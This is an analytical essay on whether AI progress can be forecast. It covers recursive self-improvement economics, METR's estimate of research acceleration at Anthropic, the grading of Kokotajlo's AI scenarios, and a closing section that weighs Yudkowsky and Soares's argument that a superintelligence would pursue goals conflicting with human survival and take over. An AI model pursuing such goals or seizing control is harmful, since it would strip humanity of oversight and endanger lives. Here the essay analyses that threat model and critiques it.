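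For example, a study published in December 2025 found that drugs favouring one step in how an opioid receptor works made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice, without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025. It also picked the wrong mechanism from four options and, when asked for a date, gave November 2029.

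GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models did worse at predicting whether an advance would happen. None got more than 52.6% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six models tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors between 4 and 26 months.

The good result on mechanisms covers only part of forecasting a method, because the models chose from a list that included the right answer, on the premise that someone would succeed. When the models had to propose a method themselves, even GPT-5.4's proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the method that worked.

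The poor result on whether an advance would happen is also hard to interpret. The researchers created questions with the answer "no" by slightly altering real findings. GPT-5.4 got only about half of the yes/no questions right even for advances made before its training data ended, which required no forecasting. The models may therefore have had trouble telling a real finding from a similar false one, as well as predicting which would come true.

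On a sample of 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given the same background material. The people answered after the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. The result still suggests that whether an advance will happen soon is partly predictable.

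The late dates are partly a result of how Wu and colleagues chose the events. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, so any guess after that month counted as too late. The set could not include advances that the models would have expected by then but that still have not happened, so those errors could not balance the late guesses. Any list of AI surprises compiled afterwards has the same bias. The 2022 tournament avoided it by fixing its questions in advance, and its forecasters still expected AI to progress too slowly.

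Wu and colleagues also wrote some questions before anyone knew the answers. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using ordinary computer programs, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, but the date should have been unusually easy to forecast because the score was already close to the threshold.

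In mathematics, a forecaster in early 2025 had reason to expect AI to advance quickly on problems whose answers a computer can check, because reinforcement learning works best on them. It was less certain that AI would solve a famous open problem by 2030, but there were several such problems, and any of several companies might solve one. A forecaster who predicted that AI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 would have been guessing.

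## Can the automation of AI research be forecast?

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems. If better systems speed up that research, each improvement helps produce the next one sooner. This feedback makes forecasting harder, because a small error in one number can change the kind of outcome predicted as well as its date.

### Two outcomes from one number

Economists who study this loop often hold the supply of chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Software efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and economists measure how quickly with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

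If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each month. If adding researchers has no diminishing returns, a thousand AI researchers working for a day discover as much as one working for a thousand days. Under these assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

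At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. Any number of doublings therefore fits within 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine, times the length of the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
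|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |

The two cases look similar at first, since three doublings take 16 months at r = 1.2 and 22 months at r = 0.8, and errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide that difference. In the long run, though, the small difference in r leaves the two runs with nothing in common. By contrast, two runs of Lorenz's model from slightly different starts at least trace the same attractor, so their long-run statistics agree.

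In practice, efficiency can't become infinite. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect limits of some kind to turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where the curve would start to flatten. They also warn that such feedback makes uncertainty grow so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

### What is the value of r?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. The paper assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, the boundary between the two outcomes.

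Other published estimates put r on either side of the boundary. In one, efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included, which gives an r of about 2.1 if research effort triples each year. Another covers only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In that estimate, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which gives an r of about 0.8 under the same assumption about effort. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

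Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho as the most detailed study of the returns to software research. The survey found that the returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

More data of the same kind may not help much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips, so r could be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. The estimates also measure only how efficiently developers train models, although the efficiency of running them matters too.

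The worked example assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, which is not yet true because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much AI would have to increase research effort for progress to become self-sustaining. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If r is 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by 15%.

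Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what Anthropic's engineers report. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, studies had found no clear speed-up from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers surveyed in 2026 said AI made them four times as productive. That works out at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity, but also that the gain per point is rising. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would be enough.

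Making AI researchers cheaper to run is also not enough if some tasks still need people. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), runaway growth occurs only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, and the slower of these two processes determines the pace.

The published data therefore cannot tell an r of 1.2 from an r of 0.8.

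### Compute bottlenecks

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If AI greatly increased the supply of ideas while the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how far reasoning can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and AI increases labour a thousandfold with no extra chips. In a standard formula for combining the two, research effort almost doubles if σ is 0.5, rises 32-fold if σ is 1, and rises about 270-fold if σ is 2.

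In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of chips need not stop the loop. But if progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, computing power may remain a bottleneck. They had limited data on wages and research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

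New algorithms may also be useful only with large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until developers had enough computing power to use them, and progress would stall without more chips.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of AI development. If training has two parts that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt, and forecasters could easily mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration.

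### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built the feedback loop into a simulation. Its main variable is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In the simulation, AI takes over more of the research as effective compute grows, which speeds up software progress.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The milestone for this stage is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In the third, AI does the research, and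 the strength of the feedback determines how quickly superintelligence follows, if it does.

Each forecaster chooses a range for every uncertain parameter, and the computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. Two people can therefore use the same model and get very different dates.

Forecasting the first stage requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. The group originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

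They also describe a simpler version of the uplift method that anyone can check by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. Starting from 1.04 would take 8.9 doublings and move the date to spring 2030.

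The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Simplifying the model can also change the answer. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a version with only eight parameters. That version, listed in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

### Dates that moved out and back

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 as the most likely year; Kokotajlo's median was 2028 |
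| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Three to five years later than in the group's previous model |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, according to all the authors |

The first row combines a later note in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) with Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had already moved a year later while the group was writing the scenario. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

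The change in November is larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. In less than three months, Eli Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. His August forecast covered a wide range of dates, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would exist before October 2070.

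The same assumption, about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it, did much to move the forecast dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of the delay to a lower estimate of this speed-up. In November 2026, METR published evidence that the speed-up was already large.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

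METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

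The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

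METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models had already sped up progress once, so a faster trend is not in itself evidence of feedback.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence was ambiguous. The estimate is still better evidence than the staff surveys that preceded it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly.

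If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra explains.

1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If each had supplied half of it, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

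2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, and σ is 1, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because her figure depends heavily on σ and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

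The pace of research could double whether r is above or below 1. If AI sped up research a great deal but ideas became harder to find even faster, progress would later slow again. If the pace kept rising without computing power growing correspondingly faster, that would be evidence of a runaway loop. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

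### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. A speed-up that large by November was very unlikely under their own model, so they discarded the model runs that did not match it and also tried several simpler extrapolations.

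Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave a superhuman AI researcher between July and the end of 2027, depending on the version. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028. The paper's own estimate is a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

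These methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because nearly all of them rely on data from one company, and several assume that a trend that has lasted about a year will continue. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly AI is getting better at choosing experiments.

Few forecasters expected a large acceleration this soon. In an August 2025 study by METR, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

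### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2024 survey on research returns and now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he traced most of their disagreement to the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data until software has improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

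The uncertainty about r supports Erdil's caution. For the loop to run for many orders of magnitude, r would have to stay above 1 even as researchers used up the easier ideas and the supply of chips limited their experiments. Data could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data. But weak evidence does not justify a very low probability either, and Erdil's estimate of 10–20% reflects that.

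Their forecasts are closer to each other than the headline dates suggest. A median of 2040 is compatible with a substantial chance of a much earlier date, and full automation may be a broader milestone than the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo thinks it is only slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027.

### What evidence could settle soon

The end of 2027 will be an informative but not decisive test of the shortest forecasts. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by then, someone who gave it a 55% chance was not badly wrong. It may also be hard to tell whether one exists, because the definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its human researchers or its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice.

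Checking Erdil's predictions for 2027 would do little to show whether he or Kokotajlo is right. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so success at either task would fit both forecasts. Failure at both would count more against Kokotajlo's forecast than Erdil's.

A second study of Anthropic in late 2027 would be more useful. If progress had slowed to its old rate despite better AI, the likely explanation would be diminishing returns or a bottleneck. If progress had reached four times the old rate while training compute grew no faster, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger. Slower growth in training compute would make the comparison even easier by showing how fast software improves without a rapidly growing supply of chips.

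AI companies could also measure some of the inputs now. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To estimate σ, a company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its teams. More easily, it could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

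Controlled trials that measure how much AI speeds up individual developers are becoming less useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to do such work without it. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

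None of this would show whether the loop could continue for many orders of magnitude. Even at twice the fastest published rate of improvement, software efficiency would double fewer than seven times in a year, and a value of r measured over those doublings might not hold for later ones.

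## How have detailed scenarios fared?

Some forecasters describe a whole course of events instead of estimating the date of one milestone. Weather forecasts that follow a single trajectory in this way fail after a few weeks. Two AI scenarios are now old enough to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first in 2021 and led the team that wrote the second, *AI 2027*.

### Why the whole story is almost certain to be wrong

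A scenario is entirely right only if every detail is right. If each detail independently has an 80% chance of being right, a scenario with ten details has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of being entirely right, and one with 30 has about a 0.1% chance. Adding a detail may make a scenario more convincing, but it can only lower the probability that the whole scenario is true.

A scenario's details are rarely independent. Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, by describing 2022, assuming his description was correct, and working out the most plausible 2023. If this method gives each detail a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones are, ten details have a 60% chance of all being right, and 50 have only an 8% chance. He wrote that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story.

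Most of a scenario's details can be right even if the scenario as a whole is wrong. If ten details each have an 80% chance of being right, the forecaster should expect eight to be right, whether or not they are independent. We therefore learn much more about the forecaster by scoring each detail separately than by checking whether the whole scenario came true. But if the details are likely to be all right or all wrong together, ten correct details may count as only one successful forecast.

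Writing a scenario can also raise questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo recalled in an interview about his old forecasts (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that he had considered how chatbots would talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached the point where people would ask them.

### What the 2021 scenario got right and wrong

Kokotajlo published the scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The table compares some of its main claims with what happened.

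| Claim | Year in the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Companies turn language models into chatbots that people pay to use | 2022 | Right |
| Revenue covers the cost of training the largest models within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | Close: Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
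| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda surges | 2024 | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| Models work for longer, in organised groups, before answering | 2025 | Right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
| The internet splits into ideological territories | 2026 | Wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he found the technical steps by repeatedly asking what developers would do next. Once they had a model that predicted text well, they could train it to hold a conversation. They could then train it to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and later have several models check one another's work. He thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years.

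He expected developers to build agents by training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Developers mostly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead. His forecast of useful agents still held because there was more than one way to build them.

His forecasts about politics and culture did worse. He expected campaigns and governments to use AI to write propaganda and to measure how well it changed people's opinions. He predicted that by 2026 the internet would have four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He also expected conservative Christians to have their own email program, social network and payment system. The scenario mentions "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won that year.

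Kokotajlo had extended a trend here too. In 2021 he thought many technology companies favoured the left and used their moderation rules to influence debate. He expected AI to make them better at this, and their opponents to leave for their own platforms. Instead, companies moderated less, some sided with Trump, and many left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it.

The propaganda forecast is harder to grade than the others. Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this", but he thinks the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he predicted, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Researchers can estimate the computing power used to train a model much more easily than the number of opinions a propaganda campaign has changed.

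*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Of these, 19 were fully right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The fully right share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. The grader considered the claim that nobody would train a substantially larger model in 2024 one of the most impressive successes, but Collier counts it as a mistake.

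### How fast reality is moving compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through an intelligence explosion in 2027. Many of its claims have numbers and dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) uses these to estimate the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

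In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. The scenario was closer on revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. A note added in July raised it to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

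The pace can be used to stretch the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take place between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. (The authors' later dates for automated research also rely on other methods.)

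These percentages look more precise than they are. The February grading covered 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. The mean pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging by category instead gives 58–66%, which the AI Futures Project prefers because computing power is not the main source of its uncertainty. The pace for time horizons was 104% compared with a typical run of the authors' model, but 66% compared with a graph they had published by mistake.

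Some of the later rise may also have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the August grading, which removed the slow result on SWE-bench. Individual measures can also change a lot within months. OpenAI's valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted pace in February, but one of the authors later told a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that it was about on trend.

### The forecast about China

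Measuring the pace of progress makes more sense for revenue or test scores, which can be three quarters of the way to a target, than for a political decision.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China's leader begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026. Companies start to share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers join a single group led by DeepCent. The group gets a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station and uses almost half of China's AI computing power.

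By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues accepted that this had probably not happened. China's AI industry has been moving in the opposite direction, which weakens the possible defence that the forecast was merely early (at 75% of the scenario's pace, mid-2026 corresponds to about December). The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have started developing their own language models. In *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, Peng (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading developer, was raising at least $12 billion in October with backing from the technology company Tencent. In late November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, still counted dozens of Chinese competitors.

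Other claims in the same chapter did well. The scenario put China's best models about six months behind America's, and Lifland and colleagues estimated the gap at about four months in August. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. Both figures depend on many companies and several years of investment, whereas nationalisation depended on one government's decision.

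The scenario's largest error concerned public attention. It predicted that AI would become much more prominent in a particular opinion survey, which showed no increase. Its authors suspect that they chose a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. But people who work on AI are badly placed to judge public attention from their own conversations.

### Nardo's argument

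These mistakes are part of the evidence for a broader claim in Nardo's essay *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026). "Alpha" is an investor's term for doing better than the market. Nardo argues that a few forecasters had an advantage on AI because they took steady trends in capability seriously when most people did not, and that this advantage is disappearing.

Nardo argues that the 2021 scenario and *AI 2027* were both much better on technology than on politics, geopolitics and culture, and that those other fields increasingly determine what happens with AI. Nardo's examples include how the public will respond to an accident, whether the United States and China will negotiate, and whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Forecasters can't answer such questions by extrapolating a trend.

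Third, forecasts have become less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario alone, for a workshop, and told one story about the next five years. *AI 2027* took a team many months and covered only about the next two years, yet it has two endings and its authors gave wide ranges of dates. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics.

The third part is the weakest. Kokotajlo was already very uncertain in 2021, but he did not attach probabilities to his story. He also told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological change in fewer years than the 2021 story, including a possible intelligence explosion, so those years would be harder to forecast even if politics did not change.

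### Is politics really harder to forecast?

Nardo's division between technology and everything else is less clear than it looks. The list of "mostly technical" successes from 2021 includes an economic forecast, that revenue would cover training costs, and one that is at least partly cultural, that companies would control how chatbots discuss their feelings. It leaves out the chip export controls, a political forecast that was right except for the date. The four listed failures all concern propaganda, censorship and persuasion. Kokotajlo derived one of them, the split in the internet, from the other three, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four.

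The sample is also only two scenarios, both with the same lead author. People still discuss the first mainly because it turned out well, so a fair test would grade every AI scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

Many of the graders are close to the authors. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own work. The outside grader of the 2021 scenario changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. Scott Alexander, who wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions, is a co-author of *AI 2027*. These ties may have made the overall marks too generous, but they don't explain why political forecasts got worse marks than technical ones. The authors had no obvious reason to exaggerate their political failures.

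*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent grader, found a different pattern. It follows 53 predictions from the scenario, and in April it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. That is 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of the 31 that had a clear result. Most predictions about capability were behind schedule, while several about security and government were ahead. The clearest example of a prediction that came true early is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI did so in the scenario, though this is also a capability.

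Evidence from other forecasts is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by half. That fits Nardo's view that economics is harder to forecast. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Trump issued such an order, but the Court had not struck it down by the time the prediction was graded.

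The failed political forecasts also all predicted changes that did not happen. The internet did not split, China did not merge its companies, and the survey results on public attention did not change. A forecaster who expected little to change would have done better in each case. But that forecaster would have missed the export controls, and someone who always expected little to change would never warn of anything important.

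Some political patterns are regular enough to forecast years ahead. The US president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. In 2021 anyone could have predicted that whichever party won the presidency in 2024 would probably lose House seats in 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, as WilmerHale (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but what they will do about AI is much less certain.

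Individual government decisions are harder to forecast. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the government to restrict some powerful model eventually, but could not have predicted the company, the legal method or the 19-day duration from trends in capability or public opinion.

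Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so predicting what will actually happen also requires estimating the chance of political intervention. If an ability has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date without intervention, a 30% chance of an intervention that would prevent this lowers the overall chance to 35%. A 60% chance of such an intervention lowers it to 20%, even though the technical forecast is the same.

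## Can an AI takeover be forecast when its path cannot?

Some forecasters think they can predict where AI development will end without predicting the politics along the way. The best-known such prediction is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that thinks and plans far better than any human, it will kill everyone on Earth. They don't say when, and they offer their story of how it might happen only as an illustration.

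A takeover need not kill everyone, because AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity's future while leaving people alive. The book's claim is stronger than a forecast of takeover, but most of its argument applies to both.

### The chess argument

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish 17. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

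Stockfish's wins are predictable because it responds to its opponent. If one attack fails, it finds another, so many different games end the same way. The book also uses the example of a lottery ticket, which Quirk quotes with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but any given ticket will almost certainly lose. This is predictable because nearly every possible draw is a losing one, not because anything steers the result.

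The chess forecast also relies on kinds of facts that we don't have about a superintelligence. We know Stockfish's goal because programmers built it to win at chess. We have records of its past games. We also know that both players start with equal forces, which matters because Stockfish could not win with only a king, however well it played. Yudkowsky and Soares need four premises to extend the forecast to AI takeover.

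1. Someone will build a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. It will have stable goals, which it pursues across different situations.
3. Those goals will conflict with human survival or control.
4. Its advantage will be large enough to defeat any resistance.

The book's title asserts only that the last three hold if the first does. If each of those three has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 73%. At 70% each, it is 34%. A defender of the book can do a similar calculation for survival. If survival requires solving five separate problems, each with a 70% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all is 17%. Which calculation is appropriate depends on whether takeover has several necessary steps or several alternative routes, as with the technologies that Gwern discusses.

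### Would it have goals, and would they conflict with ours?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers once thought the second premise was the weak point. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls telling Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill us. He now describes his arguments from that time as the kind that first come to mind and already have well-known replies.

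Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "wanting" need only describe behaviour. The chess engine Stockfish needs no feelings to defend its pieces and lay traps as if it wanted to win. Training rewards success, and systems that persistently pursue a goal succeed more often. Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI agents that work this way.

This is a good argument that AI systems will pursue goals within a task. But a takeover would probably need goals that last across many tasks, copies and updates, and Stockfish isn't evidence for those, since it does nothing between games to make sure it can play the next one. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects more broadly that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. If "more intelligent" just means "better at reaching its goals", a superintelligence will reach its goals by definition, but it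 doesn't follow that today's methods will produce one.

The chess argument also leaves open what outcome the AI would pursue. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would presumably achieve that too. Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange goals that nobody intended. People would then die as a side effect of whatever it did with the world's resources, even if it did not hate them.

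*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which doesn't store what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every weight in a network. They think training is more like raising a child. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. The three wrote the paper for Mechanize, an AI company whose work some critics consider dangerous, so they have a stake in the answer.

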